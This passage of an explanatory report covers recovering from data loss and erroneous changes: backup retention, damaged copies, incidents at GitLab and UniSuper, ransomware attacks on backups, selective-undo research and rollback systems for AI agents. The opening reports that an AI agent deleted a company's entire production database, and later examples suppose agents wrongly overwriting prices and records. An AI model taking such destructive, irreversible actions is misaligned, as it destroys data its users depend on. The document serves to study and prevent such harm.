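Crane wrote his account before he knew whether Railway could do any better. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, as Crane confirmed in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab, giving Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the customer has all its data back, that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the interface, and that Railway separately keeps offsite copies for disasters. He doesn't say which copy the data came from. At least one recent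 copy must have survived, contrary to Crane's first account, but Crane couldn't reach it himself.

Crane detected the deletion quickly and had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Almost all of the delay was therefore response time, which depended on Railway, and Railway could not tell him for more than 30 hours whether recovery was possible. In *Postgres volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong volume through the same programming interface on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Perhaps Railway's engineers found a new recovery method in between, or perhaps a widely read post prompted them to try harder. Customers cannot rely on a copy when the vendor has not promised that it exists or how long it will be kept.

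Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo the same deletion, but its programming interface, which agents use, did not. Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since added the 48-hour window to the programming interface and now also delays the deletion of backups. With those changes, Crane could have undone the deletion. But 48 hours would be too short if a volume were deleted at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody checked until Monday morning.

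AWS also gives more protection to databases created on its website. They have the longer default retention and a setting that blocks deletion until someone turns it off. In a forum post, *AWS RDS aurora cluster / instance*, Hannes asked Terraform's developers to add an option to keep automated backups after a deletion, which Amazon's own programming interface already offered.

### Records of what changed

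A surviving backup contains the old data, but a responder who wants to undo only the agent's changes also needs to know which records the agent changed and when. In the catalogue example, the responder has to tell the 200 rounded prices apart from prices that a buyer changed on purpose. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends in IT Brew that agents make critical changes through fixed scripts. These scripts can record who changed which object and when, and can also write an "undo file" containing the original state or the exact reverse operation.

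A database's transaction log has much of this information, but RDS deletes it on the same schedule as the snapshots. A separate activity log can last longer, and in some cases the law requires one. The EU's AI Act requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, but not normally tidying a parts catalogue. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but this year's amendments delayed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

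Six months is far longer than most of the backup periods in the table. But the Act requires logs for tracing risks and monitoring how a system operates, and does not specifically require them to record the previous value of everything the system changed. A company could comply with the Act and still find, in month five, that its log shows which prices the agent changed but not the original prices.

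### Deadlines for disputing a payment

For card payments, law and contract set the window, and the customer can't extend it after finding an error. In the United States, the Fair Credit Billing Act gives a consumer 60 days to dispute a billing error, counted from when the card issuer sent the first statement showing it. If the statement goes out 30 days after the purchase, W is about 90 days. Visa and Mastercard rules for disputes between banks commonly allow 120 days. In the EU, a consumer has up to 13 months to report an unauthorised or incorrectly executed payment, but must report it without undue delay after noticing it.

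These rights cover only certain errors. If an agent with permission to use a card orders the wrong part, and the seller charges the right amount and delivers what the agent ordered, there may be nothing to dispute. The buyer then depends on the seller's return policy, which often has a shorter deadline. Each charge for an unwanted subscription has its own deadline, so someone who discovers the subscription after a year may recover only the last few payments, even when the dispute is valid.

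### Why vendors don't keep everything longer

Storage is one reason backups are not kept longer. Many systems save only what has changed since the previous copy, so faster-changing data needs more storage. A database of 1,000 GB in which 2% changes every day needs up to 700 GB for 35 daily copies and up to 7,300 GB for a year of daily copies. AWS includes backup storage equal to the size of a customer's running databases and charges for the rest. In its example, a customer with 100 GB of databases and 125 GB of backups pays for 25 GB. Keeping monthly copies for longer than daily ones reduces the total but leaves fewer points in time to restore from.

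Privacy law also limits retention. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary for its purpose and, in many cases, to erase it without undue delay when the person asks. Backups still hold the erased record until they expire. The UK's data protection regulator accepts that removing one person's data from every backup immediately may be impractical, provided the organisation doesn't use the old data for anything else and overwrites it on an established schedule. A longer schedule makes the delay harder to justify and leaves more data for an intruder to steal.

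Restoring a 60-day-old backup also brings back any personal data in it that the company has since erased. The company therefore has to keep a list of those erasures, with as little personal data in it as possible, and repeat them before the restored system goes live.

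## How damage spreads into backup copies

A longer retention period helps only while some of the retained copies are still good. Mistakes can spread into the copies, and intruders may destroy them on purpose.

### Replicas and synced folders

A database server usually keeps a replica up to date by writing every change to a log and sending the log to a second server, which makes the same changes in the same order. The log doesn't record whether a change was intended, so a mistaken command to delete 10,000 customer records also deletes them from the replica moments later. Google warns engineers against the common claim that replication is better than a backup.

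A replica does protect against damage that never enters the log. If a disk fails, or someone deletes the database's files directly, the replica still has the data.

Services such as Dropbox and Google Drive copy a changed file to every device that syncs the folder. If an agent on one laptop overwrites a spreadsheet, the office computer and colleagues' laptops soon have the new version too. A device that was offline keeps the old version until it reconnects, so whoever notices the mistake should copy the file off that device before reconnecting it. Otherwise, recovery depends on the service's trash and version history.

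### How bad copies replace good ones

A backup doesn't change once it is made, but the schedule keeps replacing old backups with new ones. Suppose a company makes a copy every night and keeps the latest seven, plus the latest four Sunday copies. On a Monday, day 1, an agent overwrites some customers' delivery addresses with their billing addresses, and nobody notices.

| After the backup on | Clean nightly copies, out of 7 | Clean Sunday copies, out of 4 |
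|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (Monday) | 6 | 4 |
| Day 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Day 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Day 7 (Sunday) | 0 | 3 |
| Day 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Day 21 | 0 | 1 |
| Day 28 | 0 | 0 |

The backup job reports success on all 28 nights, and each report is accurate because the job only has to copy whatever data is there. Many backup programs also compare checksums, short codes calculated from the data, to confirm that the copy matches the original. The checksums still match on day 28 because both the copy and the original contain the wrong addresses.

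If the agent had made the mistake on Saturday, the company would have had 22 days to find it instead of 27. After the first week, the company would also have had to restore a Sunday copy made almost six days before the mistake and redo the good work done in between.

Some data is lost before any backup includes it. On 6 February 2012, Google Music started using a new version of the program that erased tracks after users deleted them. The program also removed about 600,000 tracks that nobody had deleted. A user reported skipped tracks on 6 March, and by 8 March engineers knew the scale of the loss. They found 436,223 of the tracks on backup tapes, but the program had removed about 161,000 others before they were backed up. Most of those were store-bought or promotional tracks, and Google still had the originals. It had to request new uploads of the rest from users' devices.

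### GitLab's empty backup folder

Backups can also stop working without anyone noticing. GitLab runs a website where programmers store and discuss code. According to its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the trouble began when heavy load left the site's replica too far behind to catch up. Part of the load came from a job that was deleting a GitLab employee's account after a troll reported it for abuse.

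Engineers emptied the replica to rebuild it from the live database, but the rebuild hung. At about 23:30 UTC one of them decided to empty the replica's directory again and ran the command on the live server by mistake. The engineer noticed and stopped it within a second or two, but about 300 GB had already gone. GitLab then went through its other copies:

- The replica was empty, because the engineers had just wiped it. Had they not, it would probably have saved the data, since deleting files directly is not a change that replication copies.
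- A nightly job was supposed to export the database to storage at Amazon, but the storage folder was empty. The job used a version of the export tool that didn't match the database, so it stopped with an error. It reported errors by email, and the receiving server rejected the emails because they weren't properly signed.
- GitLab had never switched on its cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers, because it assumed the other methods were enough.
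- Another set of snapshots did work, although GitLab made them only to supply a test environment with realistic data. The latest automatic one was almost 24 hours old. By chance, an engineer had made another by hand about six hours before the deletion.

The manual snapshot limited the loss to about six hours of changes, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the test environment used cheap, slow disks. L was a few seconds, so almost all of the delay was R.

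The failure of the nightly export went undetected for much longer, though GitLab doesn't say how long. The system deleted old exports automatically, so an empty folder suggests either that the job had been failing for at least the whole retention period or that it had never worked. In another case, a personal AI agent's backup failed unnoticed for 60 days.

GitLab blames the lack of testing on nobody being responsible for it. It began taking hourly snapshots, published a dashboard of backup status, and planned automated restore tests. Google recommends an alarm that goes off when no report of success arrives. Such an alarm would have alerted GitLab to the failed exports even though the error emails never arrived, but it would not have alerted the company with the wrong delivery addresses.

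### UniSuper's two copies

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, ran many of its systems in a private cloud on servers that Google Cloud reserved for it. The fund kept duplicates in two locations, and a single deletion in 2024 erased both.

According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), its staff mistakenly left one field blank when they set up the private cloud in early 2023. The system then applied a default that nobody knew about, a fixed one-year term with automatic deletion at the end. When the term ended, it deleted the private cloud without warning UniSuper, because only deletions requested by a customer triggered a notice. Both duplicates were gone by the time the blank field caused any visible harm, a year after the mistake.

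The two official accounts differ on where the copies were. In a joint statement with Google Cloud on 8 May, UniSuper (2024) said that it had duplicates in two "geographies", that the deletion had removed both, and that backups with another provider had minimised the loss of data. On 24 May, Google Cloud wrote that the private cloud was in a single region, spread across two zones. It said that backups in its storage service in the same region had survived, and that these and third-party backup software were instrumental in the recovery. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) claims that the fund would have lost everything it stored with Google without a third-party backup, which fits the joint statement but not Google Cloud's later account. The later account is probably more accurate on the technical details, because it followed an internal review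 and UniSuper's page now refers readers to it, although Google was reporting on its own error.

In both accounts, the duplicates disappeared together because they belonged to the same private cloud. In terms of the correlation factor for mirrored disks, deleting one copy was certain to delete the other. If Google's account is right, some of the surviving backups were no farther away than the deleted copies. They survived because they belonged to a different service, which the deletion did not affect.

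Recovery still took both companies several days of round-the-clock work. iTnews' *UniSuper private cloud, secondary systems taken out by "rare" Google Cloud "issues"* (2024) reports that the fund planned to restore services gradually from 9 May, at first showing members their balances as of 29 April.

A provider can also block a customer's access to its backups without deleting them. The Pragmatic Engineer adds that on 20 May 2026, Google Cloud blocked the account of Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, and took Railway's service offline. A company that keeps its live data and all its backups in one account could lose access to both at once.

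### Attacks on backups

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's data so that intruders can demand payment for the key. The intruders often spend time in the network first. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found a median dwell time (the time from intrusion to detection) of 14 days across all the intrusions it investigated in 2025.

Backups made during that time contain good data, but they may also contain software and accounts that the intruders added. Restoring an entire server from the night before the encryption can therefore let the intruders back in. Restoring a copy from before the break-in avoids this but loses all the work done since. Responders can often avoid this choice by reinstalling the software from a trusted source and taking only the data from the recent backup. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) recommends cleaning and checking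 restored systems in an isolated environment before reconnecting them.

Intruders can also use the time to find the backups and destroy them, which Mandiant calls recovery denial. Its investigators saw attackers map where an organisation stored its backups and then delete them from cloud and local storage. Some disconnected the organisation's virtual machines from the backup system. Others encrypted the storage beneath the virtual machines, which disabled every machine on it at once. Attackers also took over the systems that control logins, and in some cases locked defenders out of their emergency accounts. An administrator might then be unable to reach an intact backup. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) names users of the Akira and Qilin ransomware among the groups that did this.

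Figures on how often ransomware attackers target backups come mostly from companies that sell backup or security products. Geetoo's *A ransomware attack doesn’t start with encryption. It starts with wiping backups* reports that 89% of organisations hit by ransomware said the attackers had targeted their backups. The number probably comes from a 2025 survey by Veeam, which sells backup software, because Tech Edition's *Veeam report reveals nearly 70% of organisations still targeted by ransomware* (2025) gives a matching share of organisations attacked. Two older surveys cited in Bocada's *In A Ransomware Attack, Your Backups Are The Target* give 96% and 94%.

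Those percentages include failed attempts, so they don't show how often attackers reached the backups. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey commissioned by a security company, gives some indirect evidence. Among 1,214 organisations whose data attackers had encrypted, 66% used backups to recover, up from 54% a year earlier, so at least that share still had a usable backup of some kind. Only 2% got no data back, although 48% paid a ransom, and some organisations both paid and used backups.

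Organisations with a usable backup may still not recover all their data. Veeam's *Data Trust and Resilience Report 2026* (2026) found that only 28% of ransomware victims recovered fully and that 44% got back less than three quarters of the affected data. Veeam benefits from reporting low recovery rates, but its results are compatible with the Sophos survey, because Sophos asked how organisations got data back and Veeam asked how much they got back.

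Losing the backups also makes victims more likely to pay the ransom. In the older survey that Halcyon's *Data Backups Targeted in 94% of Ransomware Attacks* (2024) summarises, 67% of victims with compromised backups paid, compared with 36% of those whose backups were safe. Part of that difference may be because the attacks were more severe, since intruders who can reach the backups can probably reach most other systems too.

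### Searching for the last clean copy

A responder who doesn't know when an error began can use bisection, which halves the number of copies left to search with each test. Suppose there are 35 nightly copies, numbered from the oldest, and the error first appears in copy 12. The responder tests copy 18 (bad), copy 9 (clean), copy 13 (bad), copy 11 (clean) and copy 12 (bad), and finds that copy 11 is the last clean one. If each copy takes three hours to restore and test, the search takes 15 hours. Working backwards from the newest copy would take 25 tests and 75 hours.

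This search works only if the test is reliable. In the example, the responder has to recognise three bad copies. If the test misses the error 10% of the time, independently for each copy, the search has a 27% chance of ending on a copy that contains the error. A responder can reduce that risk by checking the chosen copy more thoroughly before restoring it.

Bisection also requires the error to remain in every later copy once it has appeared. Suppose an agent damages a table on day 5, a routine import repairs it on day 12, and the agent damages it again on day 20. Bisection might identify the day 19 copy as the last clean one. The table in that copy is fine, but the responder would conclude that the trouble began on day 20 and might never look for letters or invoices sent while the table was damaged between days 5 and 12.

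Each search finds only one starting date, but the parts catalogue had errors starting on 40 different days. For errors like those, it would be quicker to extract the price column from every surviving backup and look for the night each price changed. But Google warns that later changes to the software may make older backups unusable.

A restored copy can also do harm during the search if it can contact other systems. GitLab's database contained webhooks, which automatically notify outside services of events. GitLab removed them from every copy for the test environment so that tests could not send notifications by accident. After the deletion, it had to recover them separately from the original snapshot.

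A log showing when the agent or intruder made the change may let a responder skip most of the search, but Mandiant has seen attackers clear logs. Checking data in advance can also shorten the search. Google verifies records that will no longer change, such as completed transactions, and copies them once they pass, so a responder can concentrate on newer data.

### Copies that nobody can change

Protecting backups against deletion requires at least one copy outside the control of the people and programs that manage the live data. If an agent manages the data, that copy needs to be in a separate account whose credentials the agent can't reach. The backup system can also fetch the data itself, using read-only access, so the live server never needs permission to write to the backups. Kutscher recommends keeping backup systems separate from the directory that manages a company's logins, because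 an intruder who controls that directory could otherwise log in to the backups as an administrator.

The copy can also be immutable, meaning the storage system blocks changes and deletion until a set date. Products differ in whether an administrator can override this. The research firm Omdia, quoted by SecurityBrief Asia, reserves the term "absolute immutability" for storage where even the most privileged administrator cannot alter or delete a backup. Many companies appear to believe their protection is stronger than it is. They can check by logging in with the highest available privileges and trying to delete a test backup.

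A Veeam press release on Business Wire recommends the "3-2-1-1-0" rule, which means keeping three copies of the data on two kinds of storage, with one copy at another site, one offline or immutable, and zero errors when someone tests a restore. Google also keeps Gmail backups on tape, because a fault in the software that runs its disks is unlikely to affect the tapes. When Gmail lost more data in February 2011 than its internal copies could restore, Google recovered it from the tapes.

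Keeping backups separate can increase R. Google Music's backup tapes were stored offsite, and Google had to truck back more than 5,000 of them. Returning the first 436,223 tracks to users took almost a week.

An immutable backup preserves everything in it, including errors. Locking the parts manufacturer's backups for 30 days would not have saved the earliest prices, because the only backups containing them would still have expired by day 40. The manufacturer also could not correct the wrong prices inside the locked backups, so it would have to keep a list of corrections and reapply them after every restore until those backups expired.

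## Undoing an old change after later work has built on it

Even when a clean copy survives, restoring it discards all the work done since it was made, and that loss grows each day the mistake goes unnoticed. Suppose an agent updating a wholesaler's customer database gives one customer a 30% discount instead of 3%. Over the next 20 working days, staff make 503 more edits. Of these, 500 concern other customers and three depend on the discount: a quote for €10,000 worth of goods, the order entered from that quote, and the invoice for the order, which charges €7,000 instead of €9,700.

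Restoring the backup from before the mistake removes the wrong discount along with all 503 later edits. If staff need two minutes to re-enter an edit, the 500 unrelated ones take almost 17 hours. If the mistake had been caught after one day, there would have been only 25 to re-enter, which takes 50 minutes. Changing just the discount back to 3% avoids the re-entry, but the quote, order and invoice stay wrong. The ideal repair corrects the discount and those three records and leaves the other 500 edits alone.

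### Tracing what depends on the mistake

Selective undo removes a bad change and its consequences while keeping everything else. It has four steps:

1. During normal work, the system records which data each action reads and which data it writes.
2. After someone finds the mistake, the system marks the wrong discount. It then marks every action that read the discount, everything those actions wrote, and so on until it finds nothing new. Here it marks the quote, then the order, then the invoice.
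3. The system returns each marked item to its last good state. The discount goes back to 3%, and the quote, order and invoice disappear.
4. The system re-runs the legitimate actions it removed, using the corrected data. The new quote is for €9,700.

The 500 unrelated edits never read the discount, so they stay as they are. But the second step can easily mark too little or too much. If a salesperson reads the discount on a screen and promises it to the customer's sister company by phone, the system has no record of the connection. Yet the step does mark a monthly report that reads every customer record, along with everything that later reads the report. The fourth step can also go wrong, because the customer might never have ordered at €9,700.

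In *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System*, Goel, Po and colleagues (2005) tested a version of this method on a Linux server. Taser sends a log of the server's activity to a separate machine. It traces something suspicious, such as a strange file, back to the login or program responsible. After an administrator confirms the source, Taser traces forwards to find every affected file. It then rebuilds each file from an older snapshot and the legitimate changes made before the damage.

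The team staged six incidents, including break-ins and a program installed in the wrong folder, on a server whose photo-album site had simulated users. They repaired each incident after a day and again after a week, and counted how many legitimate changes each repair wrongly reversed:

| Repair method | After one day | After one week |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a snapshot from just before the incident | 633–1,877 | 2,557–5,338 |
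| Taser | 0–11 | 0–11 |

Taser also missed at most two of an intruder's changes in any incident. But these results depended on tuning. In two incidents it first marked far too much, because many programs read the same password file or album index, and the team had to tell it to ignore those files. Taser also normally treats each connection to the web server as separate, and when the team turned that rule off, it responded to a single visit from the intruder by marking a long-running server program and everything the program did afterwards. Under two of the three settings tested, Taser then wrongly reversed 415 changes after a day and 701 after a week.

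Ignoring shared files created the opposite problem. One intruder added an account to the password file and logged in with it two days later. With the password file on the ignore list, two of the three settings missed the second visit. A repair on the first day could not have shown this failure, because the intruder had not yet come back.

The count in the table also leaves out an important loss of legitimate data. In one incident, an intruder deleted records from a database, and legitimate users kept adding to it. Taser restored the damaged database files to their state before the deletion but could not recover the later additions, because it tracks whole files and cannot separate good rows from bad ones in the same file. It could therefore lose most of the wholesaler's 500 unrelated edits. To keep those edits, a tool would have to track individual records.

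Goel and colleagues warn that good and bad changes are more likely to conflict when someone finds the problem late. In their tests, however, repairs made after a week went about as well as those made after a day, and they did not test longer delays. A later paper from the team behind Taser, *Correlating Multi-Session Attacks via Replay*, says that Taser works well when an attack happens in one session and affects little of the system, but that attacks often span several sessions, which are hard to connect.

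Retro, a later system from MIT, keeps a more detailed graph of which actions affected which data, and re-executes actions as part of the repair. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim et al., 2010) reports that, across ten test attacks, Retro could often repair the machine without its user's help, but that the recording slowed programs by 35–127% and produced 4–150 GB of logs a day. At that rate, to undo a mistake that stays hidden for 40 days, as the first wrong prices in the parts catalogue did, the owner would need 160–6,000 GB of logs.

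### Rewinding everything and replaying the requests

Another approach avoids tracing dependencies by repeating all the later work. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) implements this for an email server in three stages, called rewind, repair and replay. Suppose an administrator misconfigures a spam filter and it deletes good mail. The administrator rewinds the whole server to a snapshot from before the change, repairs the filter, and replays every delivery and user request since then. The corrected filter then lets the good mail through to its recipients.

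Replay works because the system records each request before the mail server handles it, so the log contains what the user or sender wanted, such as "delete this message", rather than what the faulty server did.

A replay can also remove or change a message that a user has already read. The system compares the new results with a record of the old ones and puts an explanatory note in the user's mailbox when they differ. If the user deleted a message after reading a version that has since changed, the system can cancel the deletion and let the user decide again.

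There is much less time to recover mail that the server wrongly rejected. Once the sender has received a final notice that delivery failed, they may have phoned or written to someone else, so Brown and Patterson's system does not deliver the old message during a replay. It therefore delays the final notice, typically by four hours, and immediately sends a provisional notice that the server will keep trying. An administrator who fixes the error within those four hours can still deliver the mail normally.

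With 10,000 simulated users, rewinding took about ten minutes. The replay handled 8.8 requests per second, while users at the busiest time of day sent up to 6.7. This small difference matters because new requests keep arriving during the replay. If users send *a* requests per second, the system replays *r* per second, and someone finds the mistake after a time L, the time needed to catch up is

R = L × a / (r − a).

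At the busiest rate, R is 3.2 times L. With a 30-day window, someone would have to notice the mistake within about 7 days, even if diagnosis and repair took no time. At half that rate, R falls to 0.6 times L and the limit rises to about 19 days. A finished product could probably replay much faster, since the prototype spent most of the replay time logging in and out of the mail server for each request. But any system that replays everything takes longer to repair an older mistake.

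Storage was less of a problem. Brown and Patterson estimate that a 120 GB disk could hold three weeks of requests from 10,000 users. However, they measured replay only on a 30-minute run, so the experiment doesn't show how often a three-week replay would contradict what users had already seen and done.

### Compensating actions

The wholesaler cannot take back an invoice that the customer has already paid. It can send a second invoice for the missing €2,700, which is a compensating action, or it can accept the loss.

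Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem developed this idea for databases in 1987. A database normally groups related changes into a transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. A single transaction is impractical for a long job because other users may have to wait until it finishes. Their alternative, the saga, splits the job into short transactions that take effect immediately, and pairs each one with a compensating transaction. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but then fails to book a car, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

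A saga starts compensating when a step fails, usually while the job is still running. The wrong discount would not trigger compensation, because every step succeeded. Someone could run the compensating actions by hand four weeks later, but by then the hotel's cancellation deadline may have passed. Other jobs may also have used the results, since each step took effect immediately, and a saga does not track which jobs did.

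Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, applied the idea to users who change their instructions while an agent is working. They distinguish actions that change nothing, actions the agent can reverse exactly, actions it can only compensate for, and actions it can neither reverse nor compensate for. When a new instruction conflicts with an action the agent cannot reverse exactly, the agent goes back to just before the earliest such conflict, reverses or compensates for what followed, and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, this matched the quality of starting over while wasting about one fifteenth as many completed steps.

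Those runs had only 12 to 15 steps and used simulated tools, and the new instruction always arrived before the agent finished. In a month of database work, the same rule would reverse every unrelated edit the agent made after the conflict. Zhai and colleagues also give each action a single fixed category, although a ticket the agent can cancel for a fee today may be worthless after the flight leaves.

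### Agents that undo their own work

SagaLLM, an agent system based on sagas, prepares its compensating actions when it plans a job. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) summarise its design in *POLAR*, along with that of STRATUS, whose agents repair faults in cloud services. STRATUS divides a repair into short transactions and saves a checkpoint for each one. A separate undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken so it can reverse the latest first. STRATUS scores the fault's severity to decide whether to keep or reverse each transaction. This protects against a repair that visibly makes things worse, but it would miss a mistake that doesn't affect the score.

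AgentRewind, by Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), lets an agent return to an earlier point when it gets stuck. Each time the model makes a decision, the system saves a checkpoint of the agent's workspace files and its context (the conversation and results the model is working from). The agent picks a checkpoint and writes itself a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the context and files and adds the note.

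On 82 long engineering tasks, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Restoring the agent's context but not its files was worse than no rewind, with a success rate of 43.9%, presumably because the agent no longer knew about changes that were still in its workspace. In a separate test, Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had failed repeatedly and gave the agent another chance from the same point. It completed 30% of them with AgentRewind and 8% without.

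One task shows the advantage of going back only as far as necessary. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library and then catalogue some image files, six of which were deliberately broken and had to stay that way. It repaired the library correctly, but a wrong setting made the catalogue program overwrite the broken files. When the model continued from there, it could not recreate the originals. Starting over restored them but discarded the library repairs, and none of 26 new attempts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, the model returned to just before the catalogue step, kept the repairs and finished the task.

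The agent could learn about all of these mistakes quickly, because the test system reported the first unmet requirement each time the agent submitted its work. AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace and cannot undo network requests or changes in outside services. The experiments ended with the run, before anyone else could build on the files.

Restoring saved state also doesn't correct a bad plan. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs of agent teams. According to this analysis, restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. AgentRewind's note to itself may help here, since removing the note cut its success rate to 51.2%. Wang and colleagues also point out that a restored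 agent can repeat actions that have already taken effect outside the system, including payments.

Most agents with long-term memory probably have no comparable way to go back. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. They found much more research on collecting and retrieving that information than on recovering from errors in it, and call rollback "the rarest capability". Memory is also another dependency to trace, because if the wholesaler's agent has saved a note that this customer gets 30% off, it may enter the wrong discount again after someone has repaired the database.

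### When someone else has edited the same data

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested what happens when someone else makes a change between an agent's action and its reversal. In three of the experiments, the obvious way to undo the agent's action damaged the other person's work:

| Agent's action | Later change | Obvious undo | More careful undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited a text file | Edit to another paragraph | Restoring the old file erased the later edit | Merging the versions removed only the agent's edit |
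| Made a Git commit | Another person's commit | Going back one commit removed the other person's and kept the agent's | A check stopped the undo |
| Created a database table | A new row in that table | Deleting the table erased the row | A check stopped the undo |

In the last case, the database was exactly as it had been before the agent acted, so an automatic comparison with the old backup would have shown a perfect recovery even though someone's data was missing. A test of an undo feature therefore needs to check both that the mistake is gone and that later work survives.

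The careful methods could not always undo the change. When both people had edited the same line of the file, a person had to decide how to merge the edits. For a changed database value, the researchers saved the old value and restored it only if the agent's value was still there. This restored the old value when someone had edited a different row, but left the newer value in place when someone had edited the same row.

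Even without a later edit, recovery depended on what the system had saved. Git's usual method of undoing a commit restored the files but lost the record of an unfinished merge. In the browser tests, reopening a closed tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three recovered unsaved text from a rich-text editor. Since browser versions and test methods differed, the results don't show that Safari is worse in general.

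The experiments are part of a proposal to rate every agent tool's reversibility on a five-level scale, from no effect to irreversible. An action counts as restorable only if a complete record of the old state exists, the agent or its user can put it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The ratings are uncertain. When Sufi re-rated 148 tools with help from an AI, he agreed with only 75 of the draft ratings and judged 67 tools harder to reverse than the draft had.

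Waghmare and Sufi used small, artificial examples and did not test what happens when saved copies expire. Their conditional method could still help the wholesaler after four weeks. It would change the discount to 3% only if it is still 30%, so it would not overwrite a newer discount agreed with the customer. But the method checks only the value it is about to change, so someone would still have to find the quote, the order and the invoice.

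## Decisions made on faulty spreadsheets and data analysis

The wrong discount affected records in the wholesaler's own database, so staff can at least look there for the quote, the order and the invoice. When people read a wrong total or chart in a spreadsheet and act on it somewhere else, the effects are often harder to trace, and correcting the file doesn't reverse them.

### Missing Covid cases

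In autumn 2020, English laboratories sent their positive Covid tests to Public Health England (PHE), then the national public health agency. PHE published the daily totals and passed each case to NHS Test and Trace, whose tracers asked the infected person for recent contacts and told those contacts to isolate. Between 25 September and 2 October, 15,841 cases were left out of this process. That was 15–20% of all cases in England, according to *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2020).

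Accounts of the cause differ. Fetzer and Graeber attribute it to an old Excel format that holds only 65,536 rows, so the transfer lost any cases beyond that limit. In a letter published by UK Parliament, Dido Harding, who ran Test and Trace, denied that an old format was the cause. She wrote that some Excel files had exceeded a size threshold, so the system never uploaded them. In both accounts, the files had become too large as test numbers rose.

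The cases that got through gave a plausible daily total, which averaged 4,853 in the week before the fault was discovered. Public Health England (PHE) found the fault itself, overnight on Friday 2 October. Its *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) reports that the agency had passed every missing case to the tracers by 1 a.m. The oldest were about a week late, but three quarters of the missing cases had been due on or after 30 September.

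Staff therefore corrected the data quickly and updated the public dashboard over the weekend, but reaching people took longer. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, told MPs on the Monday that tracers had contacted 51% of the missing cases (*Coronavirus update on testing and treatments*). A week later they had reached 79%. Harding (2020) reported in a second letter that 76% of the contacts those people named had received an official notice, and just over half had confirmed it. If the people nobody reached had as many contacts as the rest, about 60% of all the contacts were notified.

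#### Why the window is only days long

A person who catches SARS-CoV-2 can usually pass it on within days, often before feeling ill, so a contact tracer's call can prevent only the infections that would come after it. *Quarantine and testing strategies in contact tracing for SARS-CoV-2* estimates that, with 50% adherence, quarantine prevents 59% (uncertainty range 28–79%) of onward transmission from infected contacts if tracers reach them three days after the original case takes a test.

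The PHE spreadsheet fault delayed contact tracing by about three days. *Impact of delays on effectiveness of contact tracing strategies for COVID-19* (Kretzschmar, Rozhnova and colleagues, 2020) modelled an epidemic in which each infected person infects 1.2 others. Immediate, complete tracing reduced that number to 0.8, so the epidemic shrank. According to the summary of the study in *The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing*, if testing takes two days, tracing has to follow within one more day or reach at least 80% of contacts to keep the number below one.

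#### How much harm the delay did

The fault affected some parts of England much more than others, apparently by chance, and Fetzer and Graeber used this as a natural experiment. The government hadn't released the locations of the missing cases, so they reconstructed them for 315 districts. For people tested between 20 and 27 September, they compared the number of cases published by 2 October with the final count in November. This identified 7,242 late cases, fewer than half the official total of missing cases.

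They then compared districts where the epidemic had been developing similarly, to see whether infections and deaths rose more over the following weeks in those with more late cases per resident. Each late case was associated with about 25 additional infections over six weeks. The result held when they compared matched pairs of districts and when they controlled for 55 local characteristics, such as employment and commuting. In a placebo test, late reporting on dates unaffected by the fault did not strongly predict later growth.

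Fetzer and Graeber estimate a total of 126,836 to 185,188 additional infections and 1,521 to 2,049 additional deaths. The upper figures would be a third of all infections and two fifths of all deaths in the period. They advise against taking these figures at face value, because infections spread between districts and don't grow linearly. The paper also gives an inconsistent estimate of 2,433 deaths elsewhere. The published version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2021), expresses the result as 63% fewer later infections and 66% fewer deaths when tracing was on time.

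A later study, *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event that resulted in a delay* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023), followed individual people and found much less harm. It compared 15,285 of the delayed cases with 43,742 others from the same days. Tracing typically finished six days after the test for the delayed cases and three days after for the others. The delay was most likely to harm people who met an infected contact of the original case before that contact knew to isolate. Among those who didn't live with that contact, 7.9% caught the virus in the delayed group, compared with 5.9% in the other group. There was no increase within households. Hospital admissions were almost the same, at 3.4% and 3.2%, and there were too few deaths to compare.

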